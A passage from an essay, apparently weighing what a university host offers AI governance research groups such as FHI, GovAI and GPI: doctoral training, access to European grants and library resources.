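Students are harder to replace. FHI began a doctoral scholarship scheme in 2018 that drew scholars from law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology. The scheme funded students already at Oxford, so FHI did not need to set up a doctoral programme. The Oxford Martin initiative offers doctoral studentships in technical AI governance. GPI placed 14 people from its economics training programme at universities including Stanford, MIT and the London School of Economics.

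GovAI trains people through its fellowship, which now takes far more people than FHI's scholarships did. The three-month fellowship can lead to a job in a think tank or a government department, but it does not confer a doctorate. It can only supplement a university education for people who want to become professors or work where employers expect a PhD.

A university host can also give a team more funders to choose from. FHI won a €2 million grant from the European Research Council for a project on decisions under deep uncertainty, and an earlier EU project paid for its work on human enhancement. Such grants go mostly to universities and established research institutes. They would have made GovAI or IAPS less dependent on Open Philanthropy, but they can also lead a team to do less relevant work, as they did at FHI in its early years.

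Libraries probably matter least in this field. A nonprofit has to pay for journals and databases that university researchers can use at no charge, and the expense is significant for anyone who studies law or history. But most new AI research is free online. Researchers who leave a university can also keep some access by holding a second post there, as Korinek did by remaining a professor at Virginia while he worked with GovAI.
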